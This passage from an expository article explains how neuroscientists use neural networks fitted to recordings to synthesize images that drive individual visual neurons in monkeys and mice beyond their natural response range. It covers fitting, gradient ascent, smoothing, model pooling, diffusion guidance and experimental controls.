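# Images Synthesized by Neural Networks to Drive Visual Neurons Beyond Their Natural Response Range

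## Visual neurons and their natural response range

Since 2019, neuroscientists have used artificial neural networks to compute images for individual neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys and mice. Some of these images resemble animals or faces, while others show curves, textures and colours with no recognizable object. Many make the chosen neuron fire more strongly than any photograph the researchers tried. The experiments began as a way to find out what visual neurons respond to. Because small computed changes to a picture can make an artificial image classifier fail, the experiments also bear on how vulnerable biological vision is to images optimized against it. An electrode can record an extreme response in a neuron, but only behaviour can show whether an animal or a person has misperceived the image.

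### From V1 to IT

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along its axon. Researchers usually measure its response to an image by its firing rate, which is the number of spikes in a short window after the image appears, divided by the window's length. A neuron in visual cortex changes its firing rate only when something happens in one region of the visual field, called its receptive field.

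In primates, the pathway that supports object recognition runs from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), then through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) puts the delay at each cortical stage at roughly 10 milliseconds, so image-specific activity reaches much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light hits the eye. Receptive fields get larger along this pathway. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reports that receptive fields at the V1 sites recorded in one monkey were about 0.8 degrees across, less than the width of a finger at arm's length. In IT, the average sizes from three studies that DiCarlo and colleagues cite lie between 10 and 25 degrees.

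The features that drive neurons also differ between visual areas. The classical V1 neuron fires to an edge or bar at a particular orientation. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* reports that many V4 neurons fire to pieces of contour such as curves and corners. IT neurons respond to more complex combinations of features, and some respond to faces or bodies. A typical IT neuron shown by DiCarlo and colleagues fired strongly to about a tenth of 213 pictures of objects, and those pictures had no obvious feature in common. Recordings therefore do not support the idea that an IT neuron detects one particular object. Mice also have a V1, with further visual areas beside it, and several of the experiments use mice.

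Each IT neuron responds to many different things, so identifying an object requires the activity of many neurons. A weighted sum of spike counts from a few hundred IT neurons is enough to tell objects apart, even when they shift position or change size. An image that drives one of those neurons to an extreme could therefore have little effect on the sum or on what the animal sees. However, DiCarlo and colleagues cite work in which artificially activating IT neurons predictably biased what monkeys reported seeing. It is therefore possible that extreme firing leads to mistaken perception, but that link needs separate evidence.

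### What an electrode records

An electrode in cortex picks up spikes from every neuron near its tip. If researchers can separate out one neuron's spikes by their shape, the recording is called single-unit. Otherwise they count the spikes of several neighbouring neurons together, and the recording is called multi-unit. Either can be called a neural site. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* calls well-isolated single neurons the gold standard of the field, but notes that the researchers who collected a multi-unit dataset with permanently implanted arrays could test about ten times as many images per site. The distinction matters for synthetic images because the image that best drives a group of neurons may not be the best image for any one of them.

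Mouse experiments often use a third method, two-photon calcium imaging, in which a microscope measures a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron fires. It records thousands of neurons at once, but in arbitrary units rather than the spikes per second that an electrode measures.

All of these measurements are noisy. A neuron's spike count varies between presentations of the same image, roughly as in a Poisson process, where the variance equals the mean. A neuron with a true rate of 40 spikes per second fires 4 spikes on average in a 100-millisecond window, with a standard deviation of 2. A single presentation therefore gives a poor estimate of the neuron's response to an image, and researchers have to divide a limited session between showing more images and repeating the ones they have.

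Experimenters usually show many images once and repeat a smaller set. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* uses multi-unit recordings from V1, V4 and IT of two macaques that viewed more than 20,000 photographs, nearly all of them once and 100 of them 30 times each. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* describes single-neuron recordings in which experimenters showed tens of thousands of photographs in total, for 120 milliseconds each, and repeated 75 of them.

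Those numbers are large for neurophysiology but tiny compared with the number of possible images. For a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, Ponce and colleagues count about 10^3,010 images in pure black and white and about 10^72,247 in ordinary colour. Most of these look like static, so confining the search to photographs shrinks the problem a great deal, but the search is still not feasible. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, fitted 15 images into each 2.1-second trial and showed between 7,500 and 15,000 different images in a session. At that pace, showing every photograph in a standard collection of 1.2 million just once would take about 47 hours of steady fixation.

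### The search for preferred stimuli before deep networks

The problem of finding what a neuron responds to most is much older than the networks now used to solve it. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, state it as a maximization. Let f(x) be the expected response to a stimulus x, and let X be the set of stimuli the experimenter allows. The optimal stimulus is

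x* = arg max f(x), over all x in X.

Nobody knows f in advance. Experimenters can measure it only with noise and at tens of thousands of points at most, and no procedure can prove that the best point they find is the best one that exists.

For decades researchers chose test images by hand. They guessed at a feature, drew stimuli that varied it, and looked for a neuron whose response changed with it. This work produced much of the textbook account of visual cortex, in which neurons respond to orientation and colour in the early areas, curvature in V4, and hands and faces in IT. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation* describes one careful example, in which Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor showed 366 designed shapes to 109 V4 neurons. Each neuron fired to a variety of very different shapes, but for most neurons the effective shapes had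 a similar piece of boundary at the same position. The method's weakness is that testing only shapes reveals only how neurons respond to shapes.

Noise averaging is a way to find what a neuron responds to without having to guess. The experimenter shows random patterns, collects those that came just before a spike, and averages them. The features the neuron responds to should remain in the average while the rest cancel out. This works for a neuron that roughly adds up light and dark over its receptive field, but it fails for one that fires equally to a white bar and a black bar in the same place, because the two average to grey. Neurons in higher visual areas have many such nonlinearities, and Ponce and colleagues judge that the technique has given no useful results there.

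A third approach uses the neuron's responses to choose the next stimuli. Early versions started from a single stimulus, changed it at random, and kept going in the direction that raised the firing rate, but they could get stuck at a local maximum. Connor's group used a genetic algorithm, which works with a population of stimuli. In the general procedure DiMattina and Zhang describe, the first generation spreads widely over the space of stimuli. Each stimulus survives with a probability proportional to the firing it evoked. The program then recombines the survivors' parameters at random, mutates them, and shows the resulting stimuli as the next generation.

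Connor, Rasquinha and colleagues used an adaptive search of this kind to study 165 V4 neurons in *A sparse object coding scheme in area V4*, and found responses weighted strongly towards sharp convex and concave curves. Yamane, Carlson and colleagues (2008), in *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, applied an evolutionary search to solid shapes in IT. DiMattina and Zhang report that repeated runs of the genetic algorithm gave consistent results, and that it sampled shapes well enough to fit models that predicted responses to new ones. Later closed-loop experiments share the main idea of these searches. The parameters of the earlier searches could describe contour but not fur, eyes or texture, so the genetic algorithms could not find stimuli with those features.

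### What "beyond the natural range" means

A natural way to judge an image found by a search is to compare the neuron's response to it with the neuron's responses to ordinary pictures. This comparison requires a careful definition of the natural response range.

A site's natural range on a set of natural images runs from its lowest to its highest mean response to those images, with each mean taken over repeated showings of one image. A synthetic image that evokes a higher mean response than any image in the set lies beyond the upper end of the range and is called a superstimulus for that site.

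The definition of the natural response range includes both S and N. An experiment can measure whether a synthetic image evokes a stronger response than every photograph tested, but this does not establish that it would do so for every photograph in existence, which remains a conjecture. As N grows, the strongest natural response can only stay the same or rise, so a synthetic image can exceed the range for a small set of photographs and fall within it for a larger one.

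A toy example gives a feeling for the size of the effect. The numbers are invented. Imagine a neuron whose mean responses to natural images follow an exponential distribution with an average of 20 spikes per second: most pictures do little, and a few do a lot. The expected best response among N randomly chosen images is then

20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ 20 × (ln N + 0.577).

| Natural images tested | Expected best response (spikes per second) |
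|---|---|
| 50 | 90 |
| 500 | 136 |
| 5,000 | 182 |
| 50,000 | 228 |
| 1.2 million | 291 |

Every row of the table describes the same neuron. Its "natural maximum" rises by about 46 spikes per second with each tenfold increase in the number of images, and the table could be extended indefinitely with larger image sets.

If a synthetic image drove this neuron to about 189 spikes per second, 39% above the best of 500 photographs, the response would match what is expected from the best of about 7,000 photographs. About one in 25 random sets of 500 would also contain a photograph that drives the neuron as strongly. A percentage above the natural maximum therefore means little without knowing how many images were used to find that maximum.

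Something like this slow growth does occur in artificial networks, where the experiment is easier to run. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, drew larger and larger random samples from more than 1.4 million photographs and found that the best activation of a network unit rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the sample size. For a unit trained to detect goldfish, the best of 10,000 photographs gave an activation of 30.67, the best of the whole collection gave 40.55, and an optimized image gave 72.42. Extending the line through the first two figures suggests that matching the optimized image would take something like ten trillion photographs, more than any photo collection could supply. This extrapolation is crude because it rests on two points, but the excess in the toy case is a much weaker result, since another few thousand pictures would eliminate it.

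### Why saturation changes the sum

Neurophysiologists could fairly object that a neuron's firing rate has an upper limit, unlike the exponential distribution in the toy example. As a neuron approaches that limit, each further improvement in the stimulus adds fewer spikes.

The same toy model can include this limit. Let x be the response the neuron would give without a limit, distributed as before, and let the actual response be 200 × (1 − e^(−x/200)), which flattens out towards 200 spikes per second. The expected highest response falls to about 98 among 500 images and about 153 among 1.2 million. A response 39% above the best of 500 now corresponds to the best of about 53,000 photographs, up from 7,000 without the limit. A lower ceiling would raise that number further. Near the limit, then, a modest percentage increase in response can correspond to a very unusual image.

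The evidence on real neurons favours the reply, at least in part. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues fitted a network to neurons in mouse V1 and computed the image that the network predicted would excite each neuron most. On average, only 1.6% of 5,000 natural images reached half the modelled response to that synthetic image, and only 0.04% reached three quarters of it. If the responses had been exponentially distributed, about 0.2% or more would have reached three quarters. The upper tail is therefore at least five times thinner than the toy model assumes, although these are responses of the fitted network and not of the mice.

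A second hint comes from macaques. Karantzas and colleagues used fitted networks to predict each neuron's responses to 1.2 million photographs, then computed the skewness of the predicted responses, which measures how far the distribution stretches out on one side. In V4, 168 of 205 neurons had a skewness below 2, the value for an exponential distribution, with graded responses around a raised baseline. The other 37 were at least as skewed as the toy neuron. The worry about N applies fully to those 37, so no single correction will work for all neurons.

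### Controls that make the comparison fair

The obvious remedy is a larger and more varied reference set. Variety matters because even a thousand pictures of furniture would be a poor test for a neuron that responds to faces. When Xiao and Kreiman drew photographs from only ten categories, the highest activation they found in the late layers of their network was clearly lower than with the same number drawn from the whole collection.

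In a living animal, recording time limits the set of natural images to thousands, or tens of thousands in the largest experiments. A fitted network doesn't have this limit. Karantzas and colleagues compared their synthetic images with 200,000 natural ones, using a second, independently trained network to predict the responses. The larger number of images makes the comparison much more demanding, but it requires trusting the second network's predictions.

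The comparison with natural images also has to be fair. Many visual neurons fire more as contrast rises, so a synthetic image with higher contrast may produce a stronger response without containing a better pattern. DiMattina and Zhang describe a theoretical result that, in a broad class of layered network models, the best stimulus always lies on the boundary of the allowed set, so if the only limit is on total contrast, the best stimulus will have the maximum contrast allowed. Researchers therefore fix the contrast. Size and position also need to match, because a photograph that fills the screen may put the useful detail in the wrong place or surround it with something that suppresses the neuron. Walker and Sinz and their colleagues matched their natural patches to the synthetic images in size, location and contrast. However, Karantzas and colleagues caution that equal overall contrast does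 not guarantee equal effective contrast for a nonlinear neuron, which also responds to how the light and dark are arranged.

Experiments also need a separate control for noise. Suppose the neuron discussed earlier has the same true rate, 40 spikes per second, for each of 500 images, and its spikes are counted over 100 milliseconds. If each image is shown once, the highest count will be about 11 spikes, an apparent rate of 110 spikes per second. An experimenter who selects that image and reports the same measurement will report an effect that does not exist. This error can favour either natural or synthetic images, depending on which set the experimenter selected the best image from.

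The solution is to choose images using one set of presentations and measure the neuron's responses to them in another. Ponce and colleagues did this for one IT neuron two days after the search, showing each natural and synthetic image 10 to 12 more times in a single mixed test. Averaging ten repeats reduces the uncertainty in the example from 20 spikes per second to about 6. Mixing the two kinds of image in one session also reduces the effect of drift on the comparison, since a neuron's responses can decline over hours of stimulation.

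When researchers show each of N natural images once and select the one with the strongest response, noise will often lead them to select the second or tenth best. Repeating the selected image cannot bring back a better one that was missed, so the synthetic image is compared with a weaker natural image than the best of the N.

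## How an image is computed from a network fitted to neurons

With a network fitted to a neuron's responses, researchers can do most of the search for the neuron's best image on a computer instead of in a living animal. They record the neuron's responses to thousands of photographs, adjust an artificial network until its output predicts those responses, and then search for the image that gives the highest output. Unlike a neuron's spike count, the network's output is the same every time it is given the same image. Researchers can also use calculus to find how to change each pixel to raise the output, which they cannot measure with an electrode. However, the best image for the network may not be the best image for the neuron.

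### Fitting the network

Walker, Sinz and their colleagues showed each mouse 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each, while recording more than 2,000 neurons in V1 with a microscope. They shrank the photographs to 64 by 36 pixels. They used 4,477 of the 5,000 to fit the network and 523 to decide when to stop fitting it, and kept the 100 repeated photographs for a final test.

The network has a core, which all the neurons share, and a readout for each neuron. The core is a stack of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, computes how well each filter matches at each position, and passes the results through a nonlinear function to the next layer. At every position in the image, the core ends up with a list of numbers called features. The readout picks one position for its neuron and takes a weighted sum of the features there:

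r̂(x) = g( w · φ(x, p) + b )

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values, r̂(x) is the predicted response, and φ(x, p) is the list of features at position p. The list w has one weight per feature, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add them up", and b is a constant. The function g keeps the prediction positive. Walker and Sinz used g(z) = z + 1 for z ≥ 0 and g(z) = e^z for z < 0, and they summed the weighted features over several levels of blur. They also added small networks that moved p with the mouse's pupil, because mice cannot learn to hold their gaze still, and scaled the prediction with the mouse's running speed and pupil size.

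Fitting means choosing the weights that make a loss as small as possible. The usual choice is the Poisson loss, which for one image is

L = (1/m) Σ ( r̂ᵢ − rᵢ log r̂ᵢ )

where m is the number of neurons, rᵢ is the recorded response of neuron i, r̂ᵢ is its predicted response, and the sum runs over all the neurons. Apart from a term that does not depend on the prediction, each neuron's part of the sum is the negative log probability of counting rᵢ spikes from a Poisson process with mean r̂ᵢ. It is smallest when the prediction equals the recording. It also allows for the fact that higher counts vary more: a prediction two spikes too high costs nearly eight times as much when the recorded count is 4 as when it is 40. Calcium signals are not spike counts, but Walker and Sinz used this loss anyway because it gave the best results in combination with their stopping rule. They stopped once the correlation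 between predictions and recordings on the 523 validation photographs had failed to rise for ten passes through the training data.

The networks fitted to mouse recordings reached 77.8% of the performance that the noise in the recordings allowed. Models of V4 usually do worse. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) kept only the neurons whose predicted responses correlated above 0.4 with their average recorded responses, a lenient threshold that corresponds to 16% of the variance. This left 84% of the V1 neurons and 52% of the V4 neurons.

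### Pretrained cores and cores trained on neurons

Researchers can take the core from a network already trained to classify objects in photographs, keep its weights fixed, and fit only the readouts to the neural recordings. They can also start with random weights and train the core and readouts together on the recordings, which is called end-to-end training.

Pretrained cores suit the later visual areas. Cowley (2023) explains that simple models made of one filter followed by a nonlinear function predict responses in the retina and V1 but fail in V4 and IT, where the internal features of object-recognition networks do predict them. These networks have tens of millions of parameters, too many to fit using only the responses to a few thousand photographs. With a pretrained core, only the readout has to be fitted to the neural data. In the V4 models of Karantzas and colleagues, the core is ResNet-50,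 a 50-layer network, cut off at an intermediate stage. The readout for each V4 neuron then needs about a thousand weights, and a penalty on their absolute size pushes many of them towards zero.

A pretrained core is limited to the features that helped with its original task. If a neuron responds to something the core has discarded, no readout weights can recover it. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* supports using cores trained on semantic tasks, such as object recognition, but even these cores leave most of the variance in V4 responses unexplained.

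End-to-end training avoids this restriction, but it needs far more data or a much smaller core. Walker and Sinz used only three convolutional layers. All the neurons shared these layers, so roughly nine million recorded responses per mouse were available to set the weights. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* also shares a core across mice, training it on one group and reusing it for others. The paper tests this approach by comparing the orientation, direction and position preferences of about 30,000 model neurons with those measured in three new mice.

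In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023), Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues compared the two kinds of core on 1,244 V4 neurons and found that which one predicted better depended on the readout. With a readout that uses one fixed position, the pretrained core predicted better, with an average correlation of 0.262 against 0.229 for the core trained on neurons. They also tested an "attention" readout, which can use different positions in different images, because the receptive fields of V4 neurons can shift when an animal's attention moves. With that readout, the core trained on neurons predicted better, with an average correlation of 0.294 against 0.276.

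In one compromise, used for macaque V1, Karantzas and colleagues started with a pretrained core, fitted the readouts for 20 passes through the data, and then adjusted both for another 200.

### Changing the pixels

After fitting, the researchers freeze every weight in the network. During training, a program computed how the loss would change with each weight. Now it computes how one neuron's predicted response would change with each pixel, and takes a small step in the direction that raises it:

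x ← x + η ∂r̂/∂x

The gradient, ∂r̂/∂x, lists how much the predicted response rises for a small increase in each pixel's value, and η sets the step size. The program usually starts from random noise and repeats the step hundreds of times. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the technique in artificial networks, gives a fixed number of steps and a target activation level as common stopping rules. An early application to V1, *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017), changed white-noise images until a neuron's predicted firing rate reached a preset level.

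Like the early searches in living animals, gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum, because the problem is generally non-convex (*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, 2025). The standard precaution is to start from several noise images and compare the results. In mouse V1, Walker and Sinz found that different starting points led to much the same image, so local maxima do not seem to have been a serious problem there.

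### A neuron that matches a template

A simple example is a toy neuron that compares each image with one stored pattern, its template. The image and the template are each represented as a list of deviations from grey, scaled to length 1 so that every image has the same contrast. Multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a pattern and its photographic negative. The neuron's firing rate in spikes per second is 100 times the cosine similarity, or zero if the similarity is negative.

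A natural patch with a similarity of 0.5 gives 50 spikes per second, and the template itself gives 100. The gradient for this neuron is always a multiple of the template, so each step of the ascent adds some of the template to the image. The program then scales the image back to the allowed contrast. If each step adds half a template, the response to the natural patch rises from 50 to 76, then 89, 95 and 98.

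The optimized image doubles the response because all of its contrast lies along the neuron's template. In the natural patch, only a quarter of the squared contrast (0.5 × 0.5) does, and the rest goes into structure that has no effect on this neuron. There is no reason to expect a photograph to match one neuron's template perfectly. A similarity of 0.5 is not unusually low, since few natural images reached half of the response to the optimized image in Walker and Sinz's models. Even a simple filter that works perfectly should therefore respond more to an optimized image than to any natural one, so a superstimulus alone is not evidence that biological vision has a flaw.

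Real neurons are more complicated than a model with a single filter, whose gradient points in the same direction, or exactly the opposite one, whatever the image. Walker and Sinz found that the gradients of their convolutional network pointed in several different directions depending on the image. When they used each neuron's most exciting image as a template to predict its responses to photographs, it predicted them less well than the filter from a purely linear model. The most exciting image shows where a neuron's predicted response peaks, but it is a poor guide to how the neuron responds to other images.

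### Reversing the sign

To compute an image meant to suppress a neuron, the program subtracts the gradient instead of adding it:

x ← x − η ∂r̂/∂x

Karantzas and colleagues ran both versions for every neuron, with the same contrast limit and 256 steps each. The approach also works for any other quantity a program can compute from the predictions, including a combination of several neurons' responses.

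Suppression has a limit that excitation lacks, because a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes per second. The toy neuron is already silent for any image unrelated to its template, so no image can suppress it further. A suppressing image is informative only for a neuron that is active without it. Karantzas and colleagues therefore measured each neuron's baseline activity while the animal looked at a grey screen. They tested their synthetic suppressing images on independently trained models, not in animals, so the evidence for those images is weaker than for the exciting ones.

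### Why the ascent can produce noise

The toy neuron also shows how the procedure can go wrong. Suppose the fitted network contains the correct template plus an error, a fine speckle pattern that is unrelated to the template and absent from every photograph. The error doesn't affect the network's predictions for photographs, so fitting the network to them doesn't remove it, and testing on new photographs can't detect it.

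Although the network predicts responses to photographs perfectly, gradient ascent will find the speckle pattern. If the pattern is twice as long as the template, the optimized image is mostly speckle. The network predicts 224 spikes per second for this image, but the real neuron responds only to the template component and fires at 45, less than it did for the natural patch.

Real fitted networks contain errors of this kind, though less cleanly separated. Natural images have little fine-grained noise, so the recordings provide little evidence of how a neuron would respond to it. A search over all possible images will therefore add whatever noise the network predicts will raise the response, whether or not the prediction is correct. Several remedies exist, and most experiments combine two or more.

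### Limits on contrast and fine detail

The simplest constraint is a fixed contrast. Without it, the ascent on the toy neuron would never end. Researchers usually fix the image's Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Karantzas and colleagues used a norm of 12 for V1 and 40 for V4 to match the typical contrast of natural images.

A contrast limit does not remove the speckle, because the failure in the toy example occurred at fixed contrast. Removing it requires some form of smoothing. Walker and Sinz blurred the image after every step, less strongly as the ascent went on, and filtered the gradient to reduce the weight of fine detail. They chose the filter's strength by looking at the resulting images, which is reasonable but means that the result depends partly on human judgement about what a sensible image looks like. The smoothing still allowed some detail,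 since the final images had sharp corners and checkerboard patterns.

For V4, Karantzas and colleagues used a stricter constraint. Any image is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and orientations, each with an amplitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where they fall). They fixed the amplitudes to the average over 10,000 photographs and let the program change only the phases. The image therefore cannot contain more fine detail than an average photograph, even if more would raise the network's prediction. At each step they also averaged the gradient over four slightly shifted versions of the image, which reduced the influence of patterns that raised the prediction only in one exact position.

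### Robust networks

Another remedy is to start with a core that is less sensitive to speckle. For each training photograph, adversarial training searches for the small change, within a set Euclidean distance, that most harms the network's classification, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered photograph correctly. A network trained this way is called robust. The training reduces the network's dependence on speckle, because a network that depended heavily on it would misclassify photographs after a small amount was added. Adding noise then does less to increase the predicted response, so gradient ascent has to make larger, more coherent changes to the image.

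Karantzas et al. and Pierzchlewicz et al. both used a robust ResNet-50 as the pretrained core of their V4 models, partly for its robustness. Karantzas et al. also report that this configuration predicted the neurons best. Adversarial training makes the network's object classification robust, but a readout fitted later can still combine the features in a way that is sensitive to noise.

### Pooling several models

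If every fitted model has errors, it helps to fit several and average them. The true template is common to all of them and survives the averaging, while unrelated errors partly cancel. In the toy example, suppose each model has its own speckle error, twice as long as the template and unrelated to the others. Averaging K models shrinks the error by the square root of K:

| Models pooled | Predicted response (spikes per second) | Response of the neuron (spikes per second) |
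|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 45 |
| 4 | 141 | 71 |
| 5 | 134 | 75 |
| 18 | 111 | 90 |

Pooling several models lowers the predicted response and raises the real one, bringing the two closer together. Walker and Sinz averaged the gradient over four networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and Karantzas and colleagues averaged the predictions of five models. In *The DeepTune framework for modeling and characterizing neurons in visual cortex area V4*, Abbasi-Asl and colleagues (2018) pooled 18 models for each of 71 V4 neurons to compute the neuron's optimized image. Their approach follows a principle of stability that *Veridical Data Science* (2019) sets out for data analysis in general, in which analysts discard the models that predict poorly and then interpret only the results that hold across the remaining ones.

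The table is valid only if the models' errors are unrelated, which is often not the case. Karantzas and colleagues point out that retraining a V4 readout on the same frozen ResNet-50 does not produce an independent model, because every copy shares the core's errors. They therefore checked their V4 images with a second network that had a different architecture and was trained end to end.

*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) fitted 80 models to human brain scans for each person and brain area, and grouped the models into families. It then computed images that should evoke the same response as a given photograph, according to the average of a family. Most of the images matched the target response closely but looked different from one family to another, which shows that averaging within a family had not removed the errors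 its models shared.

### Diffusion models guided by the predicted response

A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, describes natural images in much more detail than smoothing and contrast limits do. The network learns to estimate the random noise that a program has added to photographs. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes the estimated noise in many small steps.

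Pierzchlewicz and colleagues combined a diffusion model with a fitted network, in a method they call energy-guided diffusion. Let xₜ be the noisy image at step t and n the diffusion model's estimate of the noise in it. The number aₜ, between 0 and 1, gives how much of the original picture remains at that step. The program first estimates the clean picture:

x̂₀ = ( xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) n ) / √aₜ

It passes this estimate to the fitted network and computes the gradient of the predicted response with respect to xₜ. Then it corrects the noise estimate:

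n′ = n − λ ∇r̂(x̂₀)

where ∇r̂ is the gradient, scaled to length 1, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Since the program removes the estimated noise from the image, subtracting the gradient from the noise has the effect of adding it to the image. The step that estimates a clean picture matters in practice. Without it, the fitted network would have to predict responses to noisy images, and experimenters would need to show such images to the animals.

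Changing λ trades a higher predicted response for a more natural appearance. This is useful, but it makes the images harder to interpret, because a feature such as realistic fur may come partly from the neuron's preferences and partly from the diffusion model. The diffusion model produces colour images, but the fitted network receives only a greyscale version, so the colours carry no information about the neuron. Heavy speckle in an image makes a model's biases obvious, but Pierzchlewicz and colleagues cite the concern that adding assumptions about natural images can hide them.

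The method took 46 seconds per image on one graphics processor, compared with 219 seconds for ordinary gradient ascent. Speed matters in experiments on living animals because an electrode may stop picking up a neuron's signal before the image for that neuron is ready.

To test transfer, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues computed images for 90 V4 neurons using either the fixed-position model with the pretrained core or the attention model trained end to end. They then measured the response that a separately trained set of models predicted for each image:

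| Images computed on | Tested on | Gradient ascent | Energy-guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-position model | Fixed-position model | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Fixed-position model | Attention model | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention model | Attention model | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention model | Fixed-position model | 4.42 | 5.50 |

The diffusion images did better in every row, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the first. Across architectures, the gain was 19% in one direction and 24% in the other. These results are model predictions, and they do not confirm the expectation that the diffusion images would also drive real V4 neurons more strongly.

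The table also shows how much the response depends on the architecture. On the attention model, diffusion images from the fixed-position model reached 62% of the response to images computed on the attention model itself. Images from the attention model reached only 47% of the equivalent response on the fixed-position model. Part of that gap may come from the favorable comparison in the first row, where the models that generated the images and the models that tested them share the same frozen ResNet-50 and any errors it contains.

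## Driving single sites in monkey V4 and mouse V1

An image computed from a fitted network is only a prediction until researchers show it to the animal and record the neuron's response. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo ran this test in V4 of three macaques for *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), and Walker, Sinz and their colleagues ran it later that year in V1 of five mice. Two more recent studies returned to V4, one to record from well-isolated single neurons and the other to search a far larger collection of photographs. The synthetic images drove neurons strongly in all four studies, but how far they exceeded the natural range is less clear because it depends on which photographs the researchers compared them with.

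### Returning to the same neuron

After fitting a network and computing the images, researchers have to find the same neurons again. Willeke and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* that Bashivan's team used permanently implanted electrode arrays. These let researchers return to the same site later, but the signal at each site probably combined spikes from several neurons.

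Ren and Bashivan (2024), who reused these recordings in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, describe the design. The natural set had 640 greyscale images. Each showed a computer-rendered object, such as a face, a chair or a boat, at a random position, size and angle against an unrelated photographic background. The original experimenters showed every image 31 to 51 times and counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared. With so many repeats, noise had little effect on the natural maximum. They then built a model of each site from the internal activity of AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, and used these models to compute new images.

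Walker and Sinz recorded on the first day, fitted the networks and computed the images overnight, and showed the images on later days. To find the same cells again, they took a detailed three-dimensional picture of the tissue in each session and matched cells by position. They then checked that the matched cells responded similarly to the same set of photographs on different days.

Willeke and colleagues had to finish each experiment in one day, because they lowered a thin silicon probe into V4 for each session and could not expect to find the same neurons again. After showing about 9,000 photographs, they restarted the recording, sorted the spikes into single neurons, and fitted the networks in about two minutes. They then computed images for the six neurons that the networks predicted best and showed them to the monkey. They treated units from two separate sortings of the data as the same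 neuron only if at least 95% of the spikes matched in both directions. This left 82 neurons from 24 sessions. They excluded 27 whose responses to a fixed set of photographs had changed too much between the two halves of the session, and used the remaining 55, all from one monkey, in the final test.

Synthetic images would probably work less well on a neuron picked at random, because the experimenters selected the neurons they tested. Walker and Sinz tested 150 neurons per mouse out of more than 2,000, and chose them partly because their responses were reliable and the network predicted them well. Willeke and colleagues modelled more than 1,200 neurons overall but tested only the best-predicted ones from the closed-loop sessions.

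### Synthetic images against natural ones

In their first test, which they called "stretching", Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo tried to drive one site as hard as possible, regardless of how the others responded. Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys’ brain cells* (2019) reports that at 40 of 59 sites, the synthetic images evoked more firing than any image of a real-world object. The response was typically 39% above the site's natural maximum. The synthetic images also drove the sites harder than patterns that earlier researchers had designed to excite neurons in this visual pathway.

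Luck cannot explain that result. If the synthetic images were no better than new draws from the natural set, and the team tried ten at each site, the chance that at least one would beat the best of 640 natural images would be 10 in 650. This would happen at about one site out of 59.

MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* (2019) gives a similar figure but a looser baseline, reporting that neurons were about 40% more active than when the animals saw natural images. Read literally, this compares the synthetic images with an ordinary natural image instead of the best one, which would be a much weaker result. A later experiment showed that a well-chosen photograph can more than double a V4 neuron's average response to photographs, so a 40% gain over the average would not require a synthetic image.

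The other 19 sites did not exceed their natural maximum. One likely reason is that the models were much less accurate for synthetic images than for the images used to fit them. MIT News reports their accuracy as about 54% for synthetic images and nearly 90% for natural ones.

The main weakness of the 39% figure is the natural image set, which had only 640 images from eight object categories. That is a small sample for a neuron that responds strongly to only a small fraction of pictures. The later experiments used fitted networks to search more photographs.

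Walker and Sinz made this comparison in one of their five mice. They cropped 5,000 new photographs to the region that mattered for a given neuron. They found that region by outlining the strongest parts of the synthetic image and shrinking the outline until the predicted response to what remained fell below 90% of the original. They matched the contrast and average brightness of the patches, used the network to select the patch with the highest predicted response, and showed the mouse that patch and the synthetic image.

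The synthetic image evoked the stronger response in 114 of 150 neurons, significantly so in 52. The natural patch evoked a significantly stronger response in 11. With a 5% threshold, chance would produce about four significant results in each direction, so a few neurons probably responded more strongly to the natural patch. When the researchers showed the whole photographs that the natural patches came from, the synthetic image did better in 102 of 150 neurons, significantly so in 62, and the photograph did significantly better in 11.

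The model predictions may explain why responses to the synthetic images and natural patches were fairly close. For the average neuron, 0.04% of patches, or two out of 5,000, reached three quarters of the modelled response to the synthetic image, and the network had to find only one good patch to provide a strong comparison.

Willeke and colleagues used a similar control for single neurons in V4. They computed ten synthetic images for each neuron, cropped 5,000 photographs to the outline of each image, and kept the seven of these 50,000 crops that had the highest predicted responses. The synthetic images evoked stronger responses on average than these crops (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸). With 55 neurons, that p-value corresponds to an average advantage of roughly 0.9 times its standard deviation across neurons. The advantage was therefore consistent, but these figures don't show how many extra spikes it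 amounted to.

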